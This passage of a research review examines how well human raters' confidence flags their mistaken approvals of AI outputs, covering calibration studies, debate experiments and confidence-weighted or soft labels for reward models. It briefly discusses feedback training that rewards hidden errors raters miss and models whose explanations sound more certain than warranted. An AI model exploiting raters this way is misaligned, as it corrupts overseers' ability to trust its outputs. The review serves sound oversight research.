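Recchia and colleagues favor the first explanation. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever a source supported any part of the answer, even a part that had no bearing on the conclusion. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translates most of a Lojban sentence before choosing between two words for "cry". Confirming the rest of the translation would not show which word is correct. But the study had no group of the same size that researched the questions without knowing GPT-4's answer, so the evidence for confirmation bias is indirect. Ten people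 who worked without any AI help were right 73% of the time, about as often as the others.

Each study used one fixed model for the answers, and neither compared versions with and without feedback training. The second study is some evidence against the idea that confident false approvals come only from haste, because its participants had about 20 minutes, while Wen and colleagues' readers had three.

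Other experiments cast doubt on even the small advantage that right answers had. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback on their answers, participants were persuaded by an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and by an always-right one 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after every conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants started out very confident in their own answer.

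Wrong answers from an AI can also give confidence to people who had little to begin with. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the advice lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised mean confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Participants were looking for an answer rather than checking one, so the experiment shows how readily people take on an AI's apparent certainty, not how confident a careful rater would be.

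### Judging an answer by its explanation

Raters often have only the model's own explanation to help them judge whether its answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people can learn from such explanations. In its two main experiments, 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

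The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer. Participants never saw this number. The "calibration gap" is the difference in calibration error between people and the model, and the "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
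| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people, with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people, with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People mostly overestimated the models. For the trivia questions, part of the calibration gap may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They chose them so that the model's confidence varied evenly from low to high, and GPT-4o mini answered 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who knew the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident in the experiment.

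That objection doesn't apply to the discrimination gap, because a general tendency to trust the model too much does not affect the AUC. Participants rated a right answer higher than a wrong one in only about six pairs out of ten, compared with five for guessing. The explanations mostly didn't convey the internal signals that let the model do considerably better.

Steyvers and colleagues liken their AUC to measures of metacognition, but it differs from AUROC2 because it covers all of the model's answers, including those that participants thought were probably wrong. It therefore measures how well people judged the answers (type 1) rather than how well they judged their own verdicts (type 2). In the standard model, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.3. An ideal rater with that *d′* would have an AUROC2 below 0.59 for approvals alone, because the approved answers already look the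 most alike.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with moderate evidence of no real difference.

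Wording about certainty, by contrast, can be useful if it is accurate. Participants gave much lower ratings to explanations beginning with "I am not sure" than to those beginning with "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of unsure explanations where the model's confidence was low, somewhat sure ones where it was medium, and sure ones where it was high. People's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell.

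The researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high to get good results on the same ratings, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would on new data. The choice mattered only moderately. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could now tell when to distrust the model but didn't know enough to replace its answer. A rater who only has to approve or reject an output would not have that problem.

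The experiments used all three models as their developers released them and so do not isolate the effect of feedback training. Steyvers and colleagues mention but did not test two possible reasons why explanations sound more certain than the model's internal confidence warrants. One is RLHF, because people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. The other is that a model that has already stated an answer then writes whatever text best fits it.

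### Recent studies with type-2 measures

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether people know when they have accepted a wrong AI output. The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was a real person or a synthetic image. A card beside each face gave a prediction, which one group believed came from an AI and the other from humans. Half the predictions were wrong. Participants in the AI group gave the same answer as the card for 76% of correct predictions and 45% of wrong ones.

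Mean meta-*d′* was 0.13 in the AI group and 0.09 in the other group. The researchers take these positive values, and the rise in accuracy with confidence, as a sign that participants could reflect on their judgments effectively. But the values are low for people who were right 66% of the time. In the standard model, that accuracy on equal numbers of both kinds of item requires a *d′* of at least 0.8, so the confidence ratings seem to have lacked most of the information behind the verdicts.

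An exact M-ratio (meta-*d′* divided by *d′*) could be misleading because the paper calculates *d′* in an unusual way. Pearson and colleagues describe *d′* as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, but they count agreement with a correct prediction as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm. Their value of 0.87 for the AI group therefore measures how well people told correct predictions from wrong ones. That ability is more relevant to raters, but the ratio would make sense only if the researchers had classified answers the same way for both measures.

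Confidence was a better guide to accuracy when people judged images without a persuasive answer beside them. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of AI-generated images as legal evidence, laypeople were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated it 7. They could not reliably tell real photographs from synthetic ones, but they had some idea which images they were getting wrong. These figures pool many people and images, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in people's ability and the images' difficulty rather than each person's sense of when they were wrong.

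People are also fairly good at judging which of their own answers are correct. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, the human participants had a mean AUROC2 of 0.76 for their own answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports similar means on a test taken after practice, 0.75 for people who had practiced without AI and 0.70 for those who had practiced with an ordinary AI assistant. The groups did not differ significantly, and each score came from only a handful of questions. Both studies used different tasks from the studies of AI outputs, so they show that people's confidence can be informative but don't measure how much less informative it becomes when people check an AI's work.

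Expert knowledge seems to help people notice errors, though it does not guarantee that they act on them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings in which researchers had planted errors. The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct outputs. They flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. Agreement measures how far the experts accepted an output, so these figures do not show how sure they were about the 56% of errors they did not flag.

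### Where confidence helps and where it doesn't

Confidence was least informative about code that passed every check people thought to make. The programmers in both experiments were about as sure of work with an undetected error as of work without one. Confidence was more informative when a sign of the error was visible, such as an odd detail in an image or a contradiction in a model's replies. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, adding such a sign, an honest "I am not sure", closed more than half the gap between people's AUC for GPT-3.5 (0.59) and the model's own (0.75).

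Difficulty explains part of this pattern, since people have no grounds to doubt an error they don't notice, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Kaufman and colleagues' programmers and Pearson and colleagues' participants judged correctly more often than chance, yet their confidence reflected little of what had helped them do so. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study had access to evidence against the wrong answers but became more confident in them.

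If feedback training rewards errors that raters fail to notice, it should favor hidden errors, for which raters' confidence seems to help least. None of these experiments tested that prediction, but a simple calculation shows how less informative confidence marks would affect a developer who relied on them. Suppose raters made 100 true and 100 false approvals, and the developer can recheck only 72 of them. Choosing at random would uncover 36 false approvals on average. With two confidence marks and an AUROC2 of 0.70, rechecking the 72 less confident approvals would uncover 56. With an AUROC2 of 0.56, roughly the figure for the programmers who worked with the coding agent, it would uncover 42.

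## Can raters be helped to doubt the outputs that deserve it?

A developer who wants more useful confidence marks can try to make the percentages accurate (calibration) or make raters less confident when they approve incorrect outputs than when they approve correct ones (type-2 sensitivity). Simple arithmetic can correct the percentages, but the evidence that anything improves type-2 sensitivity is much weaker.

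### Correcting the percentages

To recalibrate a rater's marks, a developer needs some outputs with known gold labels:

1. Take a sample of the current model's outputs, get gold labels for them, and mix them into the rater's ordinary work without pointing them out.
2. For each confidence mark, work out what share of the rater's approvals of these known outputs were right.
3. On the rater's other approvals, replace the mark with that share.

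Suppose a rater named Lena checks 200 known programs, of which 60 are correct and 140 are incorrect, and approves 90 of them.

| Lena's mark | True approvals | False approvals | Corrected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 | 22 | 56% |
| 75% | 14 | 26 | 35% |

From then on, the developer reads Lena's "100%" as 56%. For the 90 known approvals, this reduces the calibration error from 0.42 to 0. The error won't be exactly 0 for her other approvals, because the 56% comes from only 50 cases and has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Estimating that share to within 5 points would take about 380 approvals marked 100%, and Lena would have to check about 1,500 known programs to produce that many.

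Recalibration can't help the developer find Lena's false approvals. All 50 approvals that she marked 100% get the same new number, so the developer still can't use it to tell the 22 false ones from the 28 true ones. The approvals she marked 100% also still rank above those she marked 75%, so AUROC2 stays at 0.60. Recalibration would reverse that order only if Lena had been right more often at 75% than at 100%.

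Recalibration can improve the ordering when a developer combines several raters' marks. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, each rater's confidence separated true from false approvals perfectly, but Ben gave higher marks throughout. Recalibrating each rater separately would turn each rater's higher marks into 100% and lower marks into 0%, raising the pooled AUROC2 from 0.75 to 1. This improvement would come from making their marks comparable, without either rater gaining insight.

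Known errors are cheaper to plant than to find with gold labels. *EduPanel* planted errors to test how well experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the planted false negatives, so results depend on which errors researchers plant. If planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own, the corrected percentages will still be too high.

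### Why the correction expires

The share of approvals that are right at a given mark depends on the model as well as the rater. Let π be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, *h* the share of correct outputs that the rater approves with that mark, and *f* the share of incorrect outputs that the rater approves with it. Then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{mark})=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

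For Lena's 100% mark, π is 0.30, *h* is 28/60 and *f* is 22/140, so 56% of the programs she gives that mark are right. If a new version of the model writes wrong programs that are twice as likely to earn it, the figure falls to 39%. If the new version gets half of its programs right and its errors are no more convincing, the figure rises to 75%. A developer who kept using 56% would be wrong in both cases and would not know whether it was too high or too low.

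Training on feedback can change both π and *f*, so the developer needs new known outputs from each version of the model that raters judge. Old ones would show how reliable Lena's approvals used to be.

### Telling raters how they did

A developer could tell raters how often they were right and let them adjust, instead of correcting the marks afterwards. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial of a visual task. Feedback improved their calibration, but it did not make them better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even after seven days of training.

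Feedback might help a rater who missed a bug more than it helps someone judging simple images, because the bug shows what to look for next time. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied did find more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results, but their confidence still didn't predict their errors noticeably better.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared three ways of improving calibration in an experiment where 241 people predicted strangers' incomes from short profiles, without help from an AI. One group first made 20 extra predictions with feedback on their calibration. Another had to name features of each profile that might make the opposite answer true, and a third bet up to ten coins on each prediction. The first two groups had lower calibration error than a control group, but betting made no significant difference.

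All three methods also made the predictions more accurate, which may explain part of the improvement. Participants were poor judges of their own calibration. The control group had the worst calibration, but it rated its confidence as more appropriate than the feedback group and the group that argued for the opposite answer rated theirs.

Feedback can also make people more confident. Participants in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* underestimated their own performance, and feedback reduced that error. Feedback could similarly help raters who are too hesitant about good outputs.

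### Trying to train insight

Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2019 that people became better at judging their own answers when they were paid for accurate confidence ratings over several sessions. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022) and found that the gain appeared abruptly between the first and second sessions. The remaining training sessions produced no significant further gain, although gradual learning should have led to one.

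The payments also began at the start of the second session, and the lowest confidence rating changed from "unsure" to "sure I was wrong". Both changes encouraged higher ratings, which can raise the M-ratio without any gain in insight. Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same payments and scale in every session. They found moderate evidence that the training did not improve insight, though they had only 18 participants and compared them with the control group from the original study.

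Feedback on confidence did not clearly help people who practiced with an AI assistant. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who received this feedback had a mean AUROC2 of 0.75 on the later test, compared with 0.70 for those who used only the assistant. The difference was not significant, but the test was too short to rule out a modest benefit.

One simple method did improve type-2 sensitivity. In *Think twice*, Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto (2023) asked people whether a grid held more X's or O's, and then had them rate their confidence twice. The second rating had to differ from the first. Participants saw nothing new between ratings, but tended to raise their confidence when they had been right and lower it when they had been wrong. In the larger of two experiments, with 23 people in the analysis, meta-*d′* was significantly higher for the second rating than for the first. In the smaller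 one, with 17 people, only the average of the two ratings was significantly better than the first. The researchers think that reconsidering removes some of the random noise in a confidence rating.

This would be easy to try with raters, but it may not help with the most confident false approvals. The experiment skipped the second rating whenever participants began with the highest or lowest possible rating, which happened in about a fifth of the trials. The researchers also excluded 14 people who had raised their confidence too rarely or lowered it too rarely, probably because they used mostly extreme ratings. So nobody knows whether a second look would have made someone who was completely sure less confident.

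### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

Raters may also need better evidence to base their doubts on. In AI safety research, two advisers in a "debate" argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer that is right half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate and consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues used for their reading task. The judges saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations from the passage. The advisers were either people, many of them from a university debate team, or GPT-4. The researchers describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF because the adviser deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time.

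| | Judges' accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 78% | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 0.17 |

Human debate had the lowest calibration error, but this partly reflects its higher accuracy. Someone who always claimed to be 95% sure would have a calibration error of 0.11 when right 84% of the time and 0.21 when right 74% of the time.

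Judges were overconfident in the 90% to 100% range in all four settings. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only slightly more often than the average verdict. This happened even though judges learned the correct answer after every session and competed for the best average score under a proper scoring rule, which penalizes overconfidence. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Without that penalty, a judge who is right 88% of the time averages −0.53 by reporting 88% and −0.81 by reporting 99%.

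Judges did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where language models did the arguing. The 21 judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, and their Brier scores were also better with debate. They tended to be underconfident, but the confidence scale stopped at 95%, which limited how overconfident they could be.

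The judges were also less accurate when they were less confident. When the researchers dropped every verdict with less than 75% confidence from debates in which the judge only read the transcript, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. If overall accuracy was 88%, the dropped verdicts were right about 77% of the time and contained about two thirds of the errors. From this one cutoff, the AUROC2 would be roughly 0.68. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every cutoff, partly because it was already more accurate before any verdicts were dropped.

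*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. In sessions with GPT-4o as the adviser, 68 judges with mainstream or skeptical views assessed factual claims. They were right 70% of the time after debate and 60% after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 (lower is better). The difference in accuracy accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between the scores, so the judges' confidence was also more appropriate after debate.

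The score with debate was still not very good. A judge who reported 70% confidence after every debate, without reading it, would have scored 0.21 at the same accuracy. Debate also made some judges more confident in their mistakes. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 9.9 points with debate and by 20.0 points with consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate and did not improve after consultancy. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Among the 27.6% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right. Splitting verdicts at that confidence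 level gives an AUROC2 of roughly 0.58. Each person judged only one debate, so this figure could reflect differences between people or questions rather than judges' ability to recognize their own errors.

Debate helps less if one side uses misleading rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories and gave one side extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These changes moved the verdicts of 369 judges toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the size of the effect doesn't show how often ordinary debates mislead people.

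### Writing down a view before seeing the answer

A rater who reads the model's answer first may never form an independent opinion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate, the evidence they considered and their confidence before they see any AI output. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people cling to a wrong first estimate.

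Recording an initial view does not prevent people from being misled. Participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues gave their own probabilities first, and many still came to believe the model's wrong answers. But a developer can use the record to see which approvals went against the rater's first opinion.

The consultancy results of Rahman and colleagues can be used to estimate how much that would reveal. The next table treats a final verdict as an approval if it matched the adviser's position. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

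| | Adviser supported the judge's first view | Adviser contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| True approvals | 121 | 62 |
| False approvals | 73 | 71 |
| Share of approvals that were right | 62% | 47% |

Approvals that reversed the judge's first view were right less often than those that kept it. Marking reversals as low confidence and other approvals as high confidence would give an AUROC2 of 0.58, about the same as the confidence ratings of the programmers who worked with the coding agent. Judges would not need any insight into whether the adviser had misled them. However, this method would leave 73 false approvals unflagged because the adviser confirmed a mistake the judge had already made.

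The method also needs raters who can do better than guessing. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges started out between 45% and 55% sure in 91% of cases, so their first views would have revealed almost nothing. Someone checking a program could instead write down what it should return for a few inputs before running it.

Splitting a question into parts may help when raters cannot answer all of it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people's confidence became more informative.

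### Asking what the rater checked

Just asking people to think about their confidence seems to do little to help them doubt an AI's wrong answers. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make decisions with an AI. Reflecting on their own confidence did not substantially change how well people relied on the AI, and they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

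Questions about evidence may be more useful. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 242 of the judges explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. But physical evidence may be especially reliable in detective stories, and better judges may have paid more attention to it. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but they did not test this.

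*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested the effect of showing people the intermediate steps behind an AI's advice. Their confidence fell after they checked the advice, and seeing the steps helped in some difficult tasks where the advice was misleading. It worked best when people explicitly considered each step, but it could also make them rely on the AI too much.

People who rate programs should be asked for facts about what they checked. Ratings of their own thoroughness have the same weakness as confidence ratings, because people who missed a defect may sincerely believe they checked well. A developer can compare the answer to "What was the largest input you tried?" with the test log. A student who approved a program after three small tests might answer "ten items", which is a reason to recheck the approval even if the student is 100% sure. A list of the tests a rater ran on the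 customer-charge function would show that none included a refund.

Asking raters what they checked works only if someone knows which omissions matter. A developer who has not thought of refunds will not notice that they are missing from a rater's list. Researchers could test whether these answers are worth collecting by having two groups of raters judge the same outputs, whose correctness is already known. One group would report how sure they are, and the other would report what they checked. The researchers could then compare how well each kind of answer separates correct approvals from mistaken ones.

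## Would weighting labels by confidence reduce the effect of false approvals?

Confidence-weighted labeling gives a label more influence on training when its rater was more confident. Developers can use it even if they cannot make raters' doubts more accurate, but it reduces the effect of false approvals only if they get less weight, on average, than correct approvals.

Suppose a share *f* of approvals is false and each approval has a weight *w*. The false approvals then make up this share of the total weight:

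$$f_w=\frac{f\,E[w\mid\text{false}]}{f\,E[w\mid\text{false}]+(1-f)\,E[w\mid\text{true}]}$$

Here *E* is an average. If the two averages are equal, they cancel and the share stays at *f*. If false approvals carry more weight on average than true ones, weighting increases their influence.

The next table applies this to the two batches of approvals used earlier to explain AUROC2, with a weight of 1 for a mark of 100% and 0.5 for a mark of 75%. In the last column, raters gave a mark of 100% to 64 of the 80 false approvals in batch B instead of 56.

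| | Batch A | Batch B | Batch B, surer false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approvals marked 100% and 75% | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| False approvals marked 100% and 75% | 15 and 35 | 56 and 24 | 64 and 16 |
| Mean weight of true approvals | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mean weight of false approvals | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| False share before weighting | 33.3% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| False share after weighting | 27.7% | 44.4% | 45.9% |

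Weighting lowers the false share by less than six points, even though the raters of batch A were close to ideal. Excluding approvals marked 75% would lower the share to 17.6%, but would also discard 30 of the 100 true approvals. Many of those are probably correct answers to hard questions, so the reward model would learn less about such questions.

When raters can mark an approval with only two levels of confidence, weighting labels by confidence reduces the effect of false approvals if and only if AUROC2 for approvals is above 0.50. To check this, a developer needs gold labels for a sample of approvals.

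Recalibrating Marta's confidence lets the weights make fuller use of her ability to tell her correct approvals from her false ones. If a developer weights her approvals by her stated confidence, 95% or 80%, the false share falls only from 40% to 38%, because the two weights are nearly equal. Weighting them by her measured accuracy at each confidence level, 80% and 30%, lowers the false share to 30%.

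### From weights to rewards

For labels of the thumbs-up kind, the weight multiplies the loss of each label:

$$-w\left[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

A weight of 2 has the same effect as including the label twice. For outputs that the reward model cannot tell apart, the average loss is smallest when the score is

$$r=\frac{\text{total weight of approvals}}{\text{total weight of approvals and rejections}}$$

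Even if weighting lowers the share of approvals that are false, wrong outputs can still score higher than correct ones. In the earlier example, raters approved a correct but laborious argument 60% of the time and a fluent but mistaken one 70% of the time. If rejections of both carry the same average weight, the correct argument scores higher only if its approvals carry at least 56% more weight than approvals of the mistaken one, because (0.7/0.3) / (0.6/0.4) = 1.56. In batch A, true approvals carried only 31% more weight than false ones.

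With batch A's weights for approvals and an average weight of 0.75 for rejections, the correct argument would score 0.63 and the mistaken one 0.67. Weighting would narrow the gap from ten points to four, but the reinforcement step would still favor the mistaken argument. If fluency made raters more confident and the two approval weights were reversed, the scores would be 0.57 and 0.73, a gap of 16 points.

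### Soft labels

Weighting labels by confidence doesn't correct false approvals that every rater makes. If all the raters approve a certain kind of wrong output with 75% confidence, there are no rejections to offset the approvals, so the score that minimizes the loss is 1, whatever the weight. The lower weight reduces the influence of these labels on training as a whole, but the reward model is still trained to score the outputs as if the raters were certain.

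A soft label passes that information on. It replaces the 1 of an ordinary approval with a probability *p*:

$$-\left[\,p\log r+(1-p)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

The loss is smallest when *r* equals the average *p*, so the same outputs would score 0.75. On the scale Wen and colleagues used, the rater's mark is already a probability that the output is correct, so a developer could use it directly. With gold labels for a sample, the developer could instead use the measured accuracy at each mark. In batch A, that would give true approvals an average label of 0.71 and false ones 0.57. In batch B, every approval would get 0.56, so neither soft labels nor weights would separate true approvals from false ones.

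Label smoothing, a cruder version of confidence weighting, is already in use. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates above 20% in many preference datasets and lists label smoothing among the usual remedies, along with filtering out suspect labels and using loss functions that tolerate errors. Label smoothing gives every label the same small amount of doubt. This makes the reward model less extreme, but like Joel's uniform 60%, it treats false approvals the same as true ones.

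### Margins and strength of preference

Developers more often collect comparisons than single verdicts. The standard reward model for comparisons, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, gives each answer a score and converts the difference into a probability. If Δ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the model's probability for the rater's choice is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ)), and the loss is −log σ(Δ). Developers have changed this loss in three ways to take account of how much better the rater found the chosen answer:

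$$\text{weight: }-w\log\sigma(\Delta)\qquad\text{margin: }-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

$$\text{soft label: }-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values for margins, weights and soft labels. In 2023, Meta experimented with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its Llama 2 models, for ratings from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Other developers have used weights of 3, 2 and 1, or soft labels from 0.95 down to 0.65.

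The three versions handle a strong preference quite differently. The next table shows how strongly each one trains the model to widen the gap, measured as the fall in the loss per unit of Δ.

| | Equal scores (Δ = 0) | Chosen answer 3 points ahead (Δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

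If the rater strongly preferred a wrong answer, a soft label limits the damage because training stops widening the score gap once the wrong answer is about three points ahead. A weight triples the push to widen the gap, whatever its size. Of the three methods, a margin does the most to widen a gap that is already large.

In the best-known test of weights based on preference strength, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) trained reward models on 6,766 comparisons, each labeled by whether the preferred answer was slightly better, better or much better. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. Its reasoning category comes closest to testing for false approvals, because it pairs correct answers to math and programming problems with incorrect ones.

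| RewardBench score | Ordinary loss | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Reasoning only | 97.9 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| All categories, after training on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Reasoning only, after training on helpfulness ratings | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.7 |

Weighting improved the overall score both times, but it improved reasoning scores only for models first trained on helpfulness ratings. The data were also unusually clean. The researchers had several raters label each pair, averaged the three most similar labels, and dropped pairs on which raters disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average. A large weight therefore partly reflected agreement between raters, and the researchers had already removed many doubtful labels before applying the weights.

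*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also from NVIDIA, reports training its conventional reward models with the weighted loss because of the earlier result. Terminology varies between papers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "margin" for a factor of 1, 3 or 10 that multiplies the loss. With those values, one wrong choice at the top level has as much weight as ten slight preferences.

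Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose by intuition how large a difference in scores should correspond to each level of preference. Their method learns these values from the data, and it matched or beat fixed values on several benchmarks. Learning the values makes the reward model better at reproducing how raters use the scale, including when they strongly prefer a wrong answer.

Strength of preference is also a poor substitute for confidence. A rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better because it has one fewer typo. The same rater may strongly prefer another answer on the assumption that a date in it is right, but be unsure about the date. Weighting by strength would give the second label more influence, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

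Many disagreements over preferences don't involve a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found conflicting preferences in more than 30% of the examples in two data sets. Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request contributed to over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one data set and 24% in the other. For disagreements that don't involve errors, weighting labels by confidence would favor the preferences of the most confident raters without affecting false approvals.

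### Weighting by an AI annotator's confidence

Confidence weighting has worked well with labels from an AI. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, call their method Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). It has three steps:

1. Train a small language model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, to predict people's choices from a set of human comparisons, usually 30% of those available.
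2. Have the small model choose the better answer in each of the remaining pairs.
3. Train a larger model on those choices. If the small model gave its choice a probability *p*, the label's weight is 2*p* − 1, which is 0 at 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 0.9 at 95%.

The third step adjusts the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the confidence weight is part of the policy's loss.

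The researchers report average improvements of 5.2% over an earlier method that used a small model's labels without weights, and 5% over human labels. The gains in their 18 main comparisons average about 3.4 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively. Some of the gain over the earlier method may come from better labels, because that method trains its small model differently. In the researchers' tests, small models trained with the earlier method agreed with human choices 55% of the time, compared with 65% for small models trained with their own.

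A simpler experiment better isolates the value of confidence. Training on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence gave a score of 70.0% for one pair of models, compared with 66.7% when training on all the labels. For another pair, the scores were 66.9% and 60.8%. The small model's confidence evidently helped pick out the more useful labels.

People's reported confidence may not work as well as the small model's weights, which come from one formula applied to every pair. People use confidence scales differently and may exaggerate. If raters learn that confident labels count for more, those who want to influence the model being trained have a reason to claim certainty.

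The small model is also likely to be most confident where the human choices it learned from follow a clear pattern. Favoring its most confident labels removes much of the random error in individual choices. But if most raters approve the same kind of wrong answer, that is also a clear pattern, and the small model could be very confident in those false approvals.

The score wouldn't necessarily expose such errors. It measures how often another reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than its answer from before this training, and that reward model may have the same weaknesses as the raters. Each result also comes from a single training run. The human labels in the comparison had no confidence weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether weighting them by the raters' confidence would have helped.

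### Weighting by people's own confidence

Most tests of weighting labels by human confidence involve crowdsourcing, in which several people answer the same question and a formula combines their answers. A reward model does something similar when it learns one score from many labels on outputs it cannot tell apart.

Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores*, developed a method that does not take anyone's confidence at face value. It estimates how often each worker is highly confident when right and when wrong, separately for each answer. For approvals, those two rates are *H*₂ and *F*₂. Together with *H*₁ and *F*₁, the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that the worker approves, they determine how much an approval should change the odds that an output is correct:

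$$\text{confident: }\frac{H_1H_2}{F_1F_2}\qquad\text{less confident: }\frac{H_1(1-H_2)}{F_1(1-F_2)}$$

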